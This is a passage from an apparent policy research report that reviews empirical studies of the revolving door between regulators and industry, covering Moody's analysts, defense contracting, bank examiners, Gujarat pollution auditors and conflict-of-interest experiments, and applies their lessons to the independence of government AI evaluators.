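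AI evaluations are harder to check. If testers warn that a model can find flaws in hospital software and the developer then blocks that ability, no attack follows and the warning may look like a false alarm. Kempf faced a milder problem because few securities default, so she used later reassessments to check the ratings. At Moody's, a separate surveillance team reviews ratings after the original analyst issues them. An AI testing body could likewise have a second team retest models some months after release, when testers know more about how to draw out the models' abilities.

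Kempf linked 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009 with the careers of 245 Moody's analysts. The ratings covered securitized finance, in which banks bundle loans such as mortgages and sell claims on the payments. She converted each rating to a number from 1 (the safest) to 21 and measured an analyst's inaccuracy as follows:

inaccuracy = average of |rating three years later − initial rating|

If an analyst rated three securities 1, 3 and 6, and the surveillance team later rated them 1, 3 and 12, the inaccuracy would be (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2 steps. Ratings that are too harsh count the same as ratings that are too lenient. Kempf compared analysts only with colleagues who rated the same type of security in the same half-year, because otherwise a collapse in the mortgage market would have made every mortgage analyst look incompetent.

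Of the 245 analysts, 66 went straight to one of about twenty leading investment banks. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to leave for one of these banks by the end of the next half-year, an increase of 5.5 percentage points from a base of 7%. The standard deviation was almost five rating steps, because a minority of ratings turned out very wrong. A one-step improvement corresponded to an increase of only about 1.1 percentage points. More accurate analysts were also more likely to leave when Kempf measured accuracy by the securities' losses over five years, which the surveillance team could not influence.

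Kempf also found some evidence of favoritism. She measured analysts' optimism by comparing their Moody's ratings with those that S&P and Fitch gave the same securities. More optimistic analysts were no more likely to get a bank job overall, but they were slightly more likely to be hired by a bank whose securities they had just rated. Even at those banks, accuracy was about four times as strongly related to hiring as optimism was. Neither relationship is statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 14 of the 66 analysts had rated their new employer's securities in their last year at Moody's.

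Kempf tested whether the prospect of a bank job changed how analysts worked by looking at 18 occasions when a leading bank first entered the market for a type of security. If a bank began to sell securities based on student loans, for instance, analysts who rated those securities had better career prospects than analysts who rated securities based on car loans. The affected analysts' accuracy improved by about one step relative to the others. The improvement came from analysts whose education and experience made them likely to leave.

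The published version of *The Job Rating Game*, which Kempf (2019) summarized, found that accuracy improved by 38% to 44% for each standard deviation increase in the likelihood of getting a job at a bank. Of the studies here, it offers the best evidence that the prospect of an outside career makes assessors work harder. Most of the other studies' results could be explained by industry hiring people who were already good.

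All of these comparisons are between analysts at Moody's, so they can't reveal leniency that the whole agency shared. Kempf concluded that individual analysts' conflicts of interest were unlikely to have been a main cause of the far too generous ratings given to mortgage securities before the financial crisis. That is persuasive as far as differences between analysts go, but those who stayed at Moody's may also have softened their ratings in the hope of bank jobs they never got, and a comparison between leavers and stayers would miss this. The same objection applies to the studies of SEC lawyers and, in part, of patent examiners.

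Analysts may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to leaving. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016) found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative had about twice the chance of promotion. A ban on taking jobs in industry would not reduce this pressure.

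Jabotinsky expected people who come from industry to favor it without noticing, which the Moody's records can also help test. Kempf identified 53 analysts who had previously worked at investment banks, 22 of whom rated securities from their former employer. They were 18% more accurate on those securities than on others, though also slightly more optimistic than the rival agencies. Knowing the old employer seems to have improved their accuracy more than loyalty reduced it. DeHaan and colleagues found no difference in toughness between SEC lawyers who had come from law firms and those who had not. Both samples are small, and neither covers people who kept a financial interest in their old firm.

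### One likely employer or many

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) attributes the mixed results in this literature partly to differences between agencies. Those differences matter, but they can't fully explain the results, because good general work and favoritism appeared together within a single workplace, both among patent examiners and among Moody's analysts. Kempf offers a better explanation, which is that researchers tend to find favoritism when they examine an assessor's dealings with the eventual employer, and benefits when they examine moves to industry in general.

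| Study | Possible employers | How visible the work was | Work in general | Treatment of likely or actual employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucca and colleagues | Banks and other private firms | Severe orders were public; examination ratings were confidential | Exits rose slightly when enforcement was intense | Not measured |
| deHaan and colleagues | Law firms, none of which the lawyer had opposed | Public court cases | As tough as colleagues', and tougher among those bound for specialist firms | No examples in the sample |
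| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Law firms that file patents, often in one area | Public records, but a huge number of small decisions | More grants, with more citations | Still more grants, with fewer citations |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | A company the analyst had rated | Public ratings | No inflation for other companies | Inflated, less informative ratings |
| Horton and colleagues | Banks that might hire the analyst | Public forecasts | No such pattern for unlikely employers | Forecasts that made the bank's results look better |
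| Kempf | About twenty investment banks | Public ratings, usually with analysts' names | More accurate than colleagues' | Banks rewarded accuracy and, to a lesser extent, optimism |

Analysts should be less tempted to do favors for the firms they rate when many other employers might hire them, as was the case at Moody's. Analysts there were almost four times as likely to leave for a bank whose securities they were not then rating as for one whose securities they were rating.

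Having many possible employers doesn't by itself prevent bias, though. Dozens of law firms hired patent examiners, and examiners still favored groups of firms located near each other. Those firms all wanted the same thing from the patent office, so leniency toward one was unlikely to offend the others. SEC lawyers also had many law firms to choose from, but those firms had reason to value a tough opponent. Both cases fit the theory that the bias depends on how many likely employers would resent toughness.

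The visibility of assessors' work explains less. SEC lawyers work in public on large cases, and the firms that might hire them can follow what they do, which fits the tougher enforcement by lawyers who later left for specialist firms. But stock forecasts are public too, and analysts skewed them anyway. Patent decisions are also public, but hardly anyone would notice one undeserved grant among hundreds of thousands. Publicity probably restrains favoritism only when outsiders can recognize a bad judgment and trace it to a person. None of these researchers compared similar assessors doing the same work in public and in secret, so the size of any effect is unknown.

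About a fifth of the Moody's analysts who left for leading banks had rated their new employer's securities in their last year at the agency. Because there are so few frontier labs, most evaluators who leave CAISI or UK AISI for one could likewise have assessed it in their last year. The evidence of favoritism toward particular employers is therefore more relevant to these evaluators than the reassuring averages. Evaluators who leave for universities or independent testing groups have less reason to please the labs, unless their new employer depends on the labs for access or money.

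## What changed after people moved, in defense and finance

Patent examiners and credit rating analysts could favor a future employer only while they still held their posts. After someone moves from an agency to a firm, the firm has an employee who knows how the agency works and whom to call there. When someone moves from a firm to an agency, the agency has an employee who knows the firm from the inside and may still feel loyal to it. Researchers have studied how defense contracts, share prices and banks' balance sheets changed after such moves. They have found fairly good evidence that firms gain, but much weaker evidence of why.

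### How many officials join defense contractors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly studied officials who move from the Defense Department to its contractors. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched the department's personnel files with tax records. Between 2014 and 2019, 100,660 senior officials and acquisition officials (such as program managers and contracting officers) left the department. In 2019, 1,718 of them (1.7%) worked for the 14 large contractors in the review. The share was higher among the department's other former personnel, at 2.5% (35,314 of 1,397,222).

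The average was low, but senior officials were more likely to join a contractor. Of the 1,689 generals, admirals and senior civilians who left, 102 (6%) worked for one of the 14 companies, compared with 1,616 (1.6%) of the 98,971 acquisition officials. Both shares understate the flow, because GAO left out officials whom the contractors had hired before 2017 and those who joined other companies. Weapons makers did most of the hiring. Raytheon employed 315 of these officials, while McKesson, a drug distributor with $2.7 billion in defense contracts that year, employed ten at most. Companies that sell standard goods probably have less use for people who know how the Pentagon chooses weapons.

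An earlier review, GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008), also looked at what former officials did in their new jobs. In 2006, 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials. From a random sample of job histories, GAO estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts under their old agency, office or command, including at least nine on contracts they had overseen or made decisions about. The contractors supplied the information for the sample and had identified only 1,263 of their former officials, so the real numbers may be higher.

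These counts measure the opportunity for bias rather than bias itself. A former program manager who works on an old contract might be calling in favors or fixing a fault that only someone with long experience of the project would notice. The law allows former officials to do such work behind the scenes, as long as they don't represent the company to the government or share non-public information. GAO did not design the 2008 review to find violations, and the contractors offered justifications for the cases in the sample. In 2021, GAO did not check whether officials' new jobs were related to their old ones. To find bias, a researcher has to compare how the government treated a firm with how it would have treated the same firm without the hire.

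Nor does a small flow mean little harm, since one official with enough power can distort a very large decision.

### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

Darleen Druyun was one of the most senior acquisition officials in the US Air Force when it negotiated to lease a fleet of Boeing 767s. She inflated the price of the lease to $23.5 billion and then went to work for Boeing. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites the case as an example of a quid pro quo. Druyun pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and received a nine-month sentence. According to *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012), she also gave Boeing confidential information about a competitor, and did both in return for a generous job.

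The guilty plea established Druyun's motive, which statistical studies can't do. It also shows that an official can help a company in exchange for a job in two ways, by slanting judgments in its favor and by giving it a rival's secrets. An AI evaluator could do the same, since the testing bodies see unreleased models from several competing labs.

Nobody knows how common such deals are. Ethics officials at the Defense Department told GAO that most big contractors take the rules seriously, and only a handful of reported violations by former defense personnel had come to light in a decade. But the department's inspector general does not count alleged or confirmed violations, and some cases end without a trial. In 2017, a product manager at the Defense Digital Service was looking for a job at Amazon and elsewhere while working on a large cloud-computing contract. The inspector general found that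 the manager had failed to disclose the talks with Amazon and had lied about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

### More contracts after a hire

Emery and Faccio studied the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018. They counted anyone who had worked at one of 187 federal agencies as a "former regulator", though many had been military officers or attorneys. In an average year, 52% of firms had at least one former regulator, and 18% had one who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. People in this second group had typically waited about five weeks between jobs, and more of them came from the Defense Department than from any other agency.

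The economists then recorded whether each agency had signed a contract with each firm in each year. They could not simply compare firms that employed former officials with firms that didn't. Suppose a radar maker hires a former Navy official and then wins a Navy contract. The firm may have sold to the Navy for decades, the Navy may have been buying more radar from everyone, or the firm may have been winning more business from every agency. To remove these explanations, Emery and Faccio estimated

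chance of a contract = effect of the years before or since the hire + firm's usual dealings with the agency + agency's dealings with the industry that year + firm's dealings with all agencies that year + random error

The three terms for usual dealings, industry and firm are called fixed effects. Each gives a pair or group its own average, so that the model uses only departures from that average. This leaves the question of whether the radar maker did unusually well with the Navy in particular. The method can't account for a cause specific to one firm, one agency and one year. If the radar maker had decided to pursue Navy work and hired the official as part of that effort, it might have won the contract anyway.

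Emery and Faccio also matched each firm that had hired a recent leaver with a firm that had not. The matched firms were in the same industry and had similar size, profitability and market value relative to their assets. The table shows changes in percentage points from the period three or more years before the hire. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Time | Recent leavers, all firms | Recent leavers, matched firms | People who had left over two years earlier |
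|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the hire | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| One year before | +2.1* | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| One year after | +2.2* | +2.5* | +0.1 |
| Two years after | +2.4* | +3.1* | −0.6 |
| Three or more years after | +2.0* | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| Average chance of a contract | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% |

Firms were more likely to win contracts from an agency after hiring someone who had recently left it. Across all firms, the chance of winning a contract rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first year, an increase of about 82% over the average chance of 2.75%. This estimate is imprecise, as the data are compatible with a true rise of anywhere from 0.1 to 4.4 points.

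People who had left government more than two years before joining the firm brought no such gain. Half of them had been out for 14 years or more, so their knowledge was old and many of their contacts had probably moved on. Recent experience of the agency therefore seems to be what matters, and it is unlikely that firms win contracts just because they employ impressive people who once worked in government.

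### Why the timing doesn't settle the motive

Emery and Faccio reasoned that firms hiring officials to reward past favors should win contracts before the hire, while firms hiring them for their knowledge should win contracts afterward. They favor the knowledge explanation because the gains continued for three years or more after the hire, and the effects of a favor done in office would be unlikely to last that long. They also found that firms hired more former officials from an agency after it tightened its rules for their industry, which suggests that firms want people who understand the rules.

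Across all firms, the probability of getting a contract was already up by 2.1 percentage points in the year before the hire, nearly as much as in the year after. Compared with the matched firms, the early rise was smaller and could be due to chance, while the later rise was larger. The share of the gain that came after the hire therefore depends on which firms are used for comparison. Emery and Faccio suggest that a firm may win a contract and then hire someone from the agency to help carry it out, but the same pattern would appear if the firm hired an official as a reward for awarding the contract.

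To separate these possibilities, Emery and Faccio looked at presidential appointees who joined a firm in the year after an election. Appointees have the power to do favors, and many have a motive because they expect to lose their posts when a term ends. Emery and Faccio found no significant rise in contracts before these moves. However, the estimate for the year before the move has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, more than four times the size of the effect they were trying to explain, so the test would have missed all but very large favors. The test also concentrates on the most senior officials, although Druyun had enough power to do favors while ranking below the service secretaries.

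The knowledge explanation has another weakness. If a former official's knowledge were winning contracts, the firm should win fewer after the official leaves, but Emery and Faccio found no significant fall. Colleagues may have learned what the official knew by then, or the official may never have made much difference.

Their definition of knowledge is also very broad. It includes technical skill, familiarity with procedures, and personal connections, so it covers both the expertise hypothesis and the information channel. It even covers contracts that old colleagues award out of friendship, which most people would call favoritism. The study is therefore evidence only against the quid pro quo hypothesis. It doesn't show whether the government chose better suppliers after the moves or favored familiar ones. A study of trade by Cen, Cohen and colleagues (2023), which Emery and Faccio summarize,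 has the same ambiguity. Firms that employed former agency staff obtained exemptions from import tariffs disproportionately often, either because their applications were better or because officials knew who was applying.

### Higher prices on simple contracts

Emery and Faccio examined how often the price rose after signing in 10.6 million contracts. Firms without anyone who had recently left the agency renegotiated the price upward on 0.86% of contracts, compared with 2.10% for firms with such a person in a top position. The increases were also larger for the second group, averaging 238% of the contract's original value instead of 188%. These results count against the idea that former officials make firms better suppliers, since better suppliers' contracts should go more smoothly.

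There could be an innocent reason, since a firm might hire a former official to manage especially difficult projects, which tend to go over budget whoever runs them. To test this, Emery and Faccio separated fixed-price contracts, which agencies generally use for straightforward work, from cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the supplier's costs and a fee. Agencies use cost-plus contracts when they can't specify everything in advance, so if difficult projects explained the result, it should have been strongest there. Instead, it was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, where the chance of a price increase rose by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 0.8%. Cost-plus contracts showed no significant change, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of about 4 percentage points from an average of 26%.

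Emery and Faccio put the additional cost to the government at $27.5 billion over the period, calculated as

(2.10% × 238%) − (0.86% × 188%) ≈ 3.4% of the original value of $813 billion in contracts

This rough figure is probably too high. It applies the average percentage increase to every dollar, but the economists estimated that large contracts, which account for most of the money, had much smaller percentage increases than small ones. It also assumes that the former officials caused the whole difference.

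Even so, the finding shows how inside knowledge can cost the public money. Someone who has worked at an agency knows how it handles changes to a contract. A firm with that information can bid low, win, and raise the price later without any favor from the agency. Emery and Faccio conclude that firms gain knowledge at the government's expense. Another possible explanation is that officials approve increases more readily when a friend asks. Both would produce the same record. Stricter terms for changing a contract would help in either case, but a ban on contact with former colleagues would help only if friendship were the reason.

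*Political Connections of the Boards of Directors* (Wang, 2014) found that defense contractors with politically connected boards had smaller excess profits than others, while a "corruption hypothesis" would predict larger ones. The connected firms could still have charged higher prices, because a price increase can pay for inefficiency instead of adding to profit. Political connections also include more than recent service at an agency, so the studies do not measure quite the same thing.

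### What investors expected

Contract records capture only some of what a firm might gain from a friend in government, who might also shape strategy, approve a merger or pass on news of a coming decision. Luechinger and Moser tried to measure the whole value by looking at how share prices moved when someone changed jobs. They examined every Defense Department post that requires Senate confirmation, from George H. W. Bush's presidency through Obama's first term. They found 85 usable cases in which an appointee had ties to a listed company and 85 in which a former appointee joined one.

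Share prices move every day for unrelated reasons, so the economists calculated an abnormal return for each announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α and β come from the share's returns before the announcement. If a share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%, and the market rises 0.5%, the share should rise 0.6%. If it rises 1.4% instead, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

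On the day the government announced it was appointing someone from a company, the company's shares had an average abnormal return of 0.82%, or $164 million for a company worth $20 billion. The return was 1.20% when the news was less expected, and it was also larger for the highest posts. The economists found no such effect when they repeated the test using dates weeks or months before the announcements. When an appointee withdrew or died, the shares fell by about half a percent, though with only 13 cases this could be chance.

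The gains remained when Luechinger and Moser adjusted for how the company's industry had moved, and in the published version of the paper, Luechinger and Moser (2014) found no effect on close competitors. So investors expected a benefit for the appointee's own company, not for all defense companies, which would not be a conflict of interest. They seem to have been at least partly right, because Luechinger and Moser also found that political connections increased the volume of a firm's government contracts. Koch, Luechinger and Moser, in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, found a similar pattern for Donald Trump's first-term cabinet and Joe Biden's cabinet. Shares of firms connected to a nominee rose strongly, while those of firms connected to a runner-up dropped modestly.

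The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Luechinger and Moser describe a 2006 study in which Fisman and colleagues examined companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney, who had run the oil services company Halliburton. Important news about Cheney, including his health, had no significant effect on the companies' share prices. But the study covered only one politician, who was under intense scrutiny. An assistant secretary attracts much less attention and may be more involved in individual contracts.

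Moves from government to industry had a similar but less certain effect. Shares rose by 0.79% on the day a company announced it was hiring a former appointee, but this result is statistically significant only by a looser standard and depends partly on a few extreme cases. Almost nobody foresees these hires, so the fair comparison is with the 1.20% rise for less expected government appointments. Investors may therefore have valued having a company's former colleague in government more than the company's hiring of a former official, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

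These gains could have causes other than conflicts of interest, though Luechinger and Moser say it is hard to think of any. A company that hires someone from government may gain because the person is good at the job. A company whose executive is appointed to government may gain because the executive sincerely favors policies that help it. One of Luechinger and Moser's own examples is Thomas White, who pushed to privatize the utilities on army bases as an executive at Enron, an energy company, and again as secretary of the army. He might have been helping Enron, but an honest belief in privatization would have led to the same policy and the same gain for the company. Investors who expect a policy have no reason to care about the motive behind it.

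### Safer banks, or safer-looking ones

If the expertise hypothesis is right, a firm's real risks should fall after it hires an official. The best evidence for this is *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017), which studied American financial firms that hired former staff of their regulators between 2001 and 2015. Investors welcomed these hires too, with an average return of 0.6% on the day of the announcement. Several measures of the firm's risk fell in the quarter after the hire.

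One of those measures, idiosyncratic volatility (how much a share price moves for reasons specific to the company), fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Shive and Forster also found that the firms borrowed less relative to their own funds and paid out less in dividends. Firms that employed former regulators were more likely to have an executive in charge of risk and a board committee devoted to it. Most of the results were stronger for people from agencies that directly supervise how much risk banks take, such as the Federal Reserve, than for those from agencies that police markets. They did not appear when a firm hired executives with no regulatory experience or people from an agency that didn't regulate it.

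A fall in volatility is ambiguous, because share prices become steadier if a bank takes fewer risks, but also if investors expect its regulators to treat it gently or rescue it. Gentle treatment or a rescue would protect shareholders without making the public safer. Shive and Forster found little sign of gentler treatment in the number of enforcement actions or the size of fines in the two years before and after a hire. However, they could see only public actions, and bank supervisors settle a great deal in private. The economists concluded that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant".

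The balance-sheet results are more reassuring, because a bank that cuts its dividend keeps more money to absorb losses. But people who have worked for a regulator know which figures it watches. Bank capital rules often count some assets as safer than others, so a bank can improve a ratio by moving into assets whose risk the rules understate. A simple measure of borrowing is harder to improve this way. The results suggest that part of the reduction in risk was real. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the losses of banks that had hired former regulators with the losses of similar banks that hadn't during a crisis.

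It's also unclear whether the former regulators caused the drop in risk. One new executive rarely changes a bank's balance sheet much within three months. Shive and Forster think that banks hire from their regulators when they have already seen a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator told them to. In support, they point to chief executives who gained regulatory experience because member banks elected them to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. These executives' own banks had not chosen to hire a regulator, and the banks' risk did not fall. The comparison is imperfect, since sitting on such a board teaches much less about supervision than years as an examiner. But it suggests that banks often hired former regulators as part of efforts already under way to reduce risk.

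An AI lab that hired a former government evaluator might likewise build safer models, or it might get better at passing the tests the evaluator used to run. Its test results would improve either way. Only tests the evaluator had never seen could reveal which had happened, so an agency that wants to know should keep some in reserve.

### Officials who came from industry

The most direct evidence about officials who come from industry is how they treat their former employers. Gerald Cann ran undersea warfare at General Dynamics, a weapons maker, before becoming the Navy's assistant secretary for research and acquisition. According to Luechinger and Moser, he then had to choose among three anti-submarine weapons, one of which he had developed at the company. That experience made him unusually well placed to know the weapon's flaws but also gave him an unusually strong reason to overlook them.

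Recusal should prevent such situations, but governments often make exceptions. William Lynn, a Raytheon executive whom Obama nominated as deputy defense secretary in 2009, received a waiver on the same day Obama tightened the recusal rules. A spokesman for the president said even the toughest rules need reasonable exceptions. If the best-informed candidates all come from a few companies, recusal would keep them out of the decisions for which the agency will most want them.

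Political scientists have looked for a more general pattern in the votes of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. Emery and Faccio summarize two of these studies, with conflicting results. William Gormley's *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (1979) found that moves from broadcasting into the commission were associated with more decisions that favored broadcasters. Jeffrey Cohen's *The Dynamics of the "Revolving Door" on the FCC* (1986) followed commissioners into and out of office, and found that an industry background explained little about how they voted. Cohen also found that lenient commissioners were less likely to move to the industry afterward. Similarly, tough SEC lawyers later did well at specialist law firms.

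The commission had only seven members at the time, so one or two unusual people could change the result. Presidents also choose the commissioners, and a president who wants lighter regulation might appoint a broadcaster for that reason. The broadcaster's votes would then reflect the president's policy as much as any loyalty to old colleagues. A vote in favor of broadcasters may also be the right decision. Nobody can check these votes against later outcomes the way Kempf checked credit ratings, so even a clear pattern in them would not show who was biased.

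Senior officials may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they decide what the staff work on. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), the law professors James Cox and Randall Thomas argued that the debate about the SEC had focused too much on staff who leave and too little on elite lawyers who join from large firms in senior posts. Their concern is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture, since such lawyers may have spent years seeing enforcement from the viewpoint of the companies they defended. DeHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from law firms were as tough as the rest, but they studied the lawyers who handled cases, not the leaders who set priorities.

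To find out whether leaders from industry steer an agency away from certain questions, a researcher would have to compare the agency's choice of cases before and after a new leader arrives, and allow for whatever else changed at the same time, including the president. Comparing how individual assessors answer the remaining questions won't reveal it. To study an AI testing body this way, a researcher would need a record of which dangers it chose to test for, which models it tested first, and who made those choices.

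## Experiments and rule changes that altered assessors' incentives

A patent examiner's record shows what the examiner decided, but not what the same person would have decided with no prospect of a law firm job. To get closer to that comparison, researchers have studied cases where someone else changed the assessor's incentives or replaced one assessor with another. The experiments below changed who chose and paid the assessors, or whose side they were on, and a fixed schedule changed which agency examined a bank. These changes didn't affect anyone's chance of a job in industry, so they provide only indirect evidence about career moves. Changes in the laws on officials' later jobs provide a direct test, but those laws were not randomly assigned.

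### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

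The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. In this group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a factory could not dismiss its auditor or reward a favorable report. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

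The repeat readings, or backchecks, gave the economists an independent measurement of the same thing at nearly the same time, which most career studies lack. Near the end of the second year, they also backchecked a sample of the factories that had hired their own auditors. The table shows the share of readings for particulates (soot and dust) that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Factories | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
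|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Auditors whom the factories had hired reported that 93% of them met the particulate limit, but 59% of the backchecks were above it. These auditors seem to have invented numbers that were low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, the economists measured the problem as

false compliance = share of audit readings within the limit − share of backchecks within the limit

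Auditors overstated the share of pollution readings that met the limit by 29 percentage points at factories that hired their own auditors and by about 5 points at factories with assigned auditors, a reduction of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they were 18 points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when researchers assigned them than when factories hired them. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

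About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap those readings, though they think the readings were genuine. They think the dirtiest factories reduced pollution most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories. AI testing bodies have no such power, so more honest evaluations might do less to change how labs behave.

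The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, but all the assigned auditors became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the time might explain the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work, and an auditor who faces checks but needs the factory's business next year still profits from a reputation for leniency.

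The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked, but it did not test the effect of career moves. Like auditors under the experiment's new rules, evaluators at a government body are neither chosen nor paid by the firm they assess. But if they hope to work for that firm later, a reputation for leniency could help them, much as it helped auditors who wanted to be rehired. The experiment suggests that independently repeating some of the evaluators' tests would make such leniency harder to hide.

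### Bias that people don't notice in themselves

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined whether people favor a client even when they are trying to be accurate. Volunteers in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same information about the company. The agents first advised their clients openly on its value, then gave the experimenters an estimate that the clients would not see. Agents earned an extra $3 if this private estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

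The agents therefore had a reason to set aside their clients' interests when making their private estimates, but the estimates still favored their clients. Agents for the seller valued the company at $17.6 million on average, while agents for the buyer valued it at $9.8 million.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents for their main task. Some received a flat fee, some received more if their client got a good price, and some hoped that the client would give them further business worth up to $10. This last arrangement is the most similar to hoping for a later job. The method of payment made no significant difference to the bias in the private estimates, but with only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and payment, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The experiment shows that taking a side is enough to bias people, but it doesn't rule out that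 rewards add to the bias.

In another experiment, every agent received a flat fee, but some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The seller's agents still gave higher private estimates than the buyer's agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, though that difference could be due to chance.

Most agents realized that their role had affected them, but not how much. In the experiment that varied payment, the seller's agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and the buyer's agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.1 million. These perceived effects add up to about $1 million, while the gap between the two groups' estimates was nearly $8 million. Agents were no more likely to bet on their estimates when the estimates were accurate.

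The agents saw their clients' valuations before giving their own, and their private estimates tended to follow those valuations. This explains only part of the bias, because the gap between the two sides remained after the researchers adjusted for it. But an AI evaluator who reads a lab's safety assessment before testing the model might similarly be drawn toward the lab's conclusions, even with no career tie to the lab.

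The agents were mostly young people who had answered advertisements on campuses and in newspapers, and professionals with a reputation to protect might do better. Moore and colleagues therefore gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Auditors told that they were working for the company accepted its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those told that they were working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, and a related test of how favorably the auditors valued items in the accounts narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the difference appeared even though the tie was imaginary and the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title on their consent form mentioned auditor independence and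 bias.

Moore and colleagues attribute the bias to memory and attention. Someone who has been arguing for a high price easily remembers the reasons for it and has thought less about the reasons for a low one. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

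If that is right, an assessor's good faith is weak evidence of an accurate assessment. Threats of punishment also do less than they would if bias were deliberate, because people can't decide to stop doing something they don't know they are doing. Disclosure is limited too, because it shows readers that an assessor has a tie but not how much to adjust the assessment, and the assessor may not know either. Readers who had corrected for bias using the agents' own estimates would have removed only about an eighth of the gap. According to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, disclosure is often ineffective because people find it hard to ignore bad advice, and it sometimes makes matters worse. But disclosure is still needed so that public bodies can ask people with ties to stand aside and researchers can measure the effects of those ties.

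These experiments tested loyalty to a current client, so they apply best to people who work for a lab and the government at the same time. They are weaker evidence about former employees, because the agents gave their private estimates soon after advising their clients. They show that people can't set aside a partisan role when asked, but not whether it still influences them months or years after they leave a job.

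### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Two examiners may rate the same bank differently because the bank has changed or because it chose a friendlier examiner. Since the mid-1990s, American law has largely prevented that choice at many state-chartered banks, where federal and state examiners take turns every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (the soundest) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare the ratings each bank received from 1996 to 2010.

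Federal examiners were consistently tougher. They made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points after its first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 points at the state examination that followed. These averages are small because most examinations leave the rating unchanged. Moving from a state to a federal examiner shifted a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation in its own ratings over time. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Some banks also adjusted their books in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, so the ratings may understate the difference in toughness.

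To check whether the federal examiners were too harsh, the economists looked at what happened to the banks later. They found that a bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" when the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. But regulators define a problem bank as one rated 4 or 5, so a harsh federal examiner could help create the outcome that seems to justify the harshness. The economists adjusted for each bank's earlier ratings, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

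Outcomes that don't depend on ratings also suggest that state examiners were too lenient. States with wider gaps had more bank failures, their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money, and the assets of their troubled banks sold at larger discounts. But a weak local economy could both cause bank failures and make state officials reluctant to crack down. Unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency that the economists found. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider.

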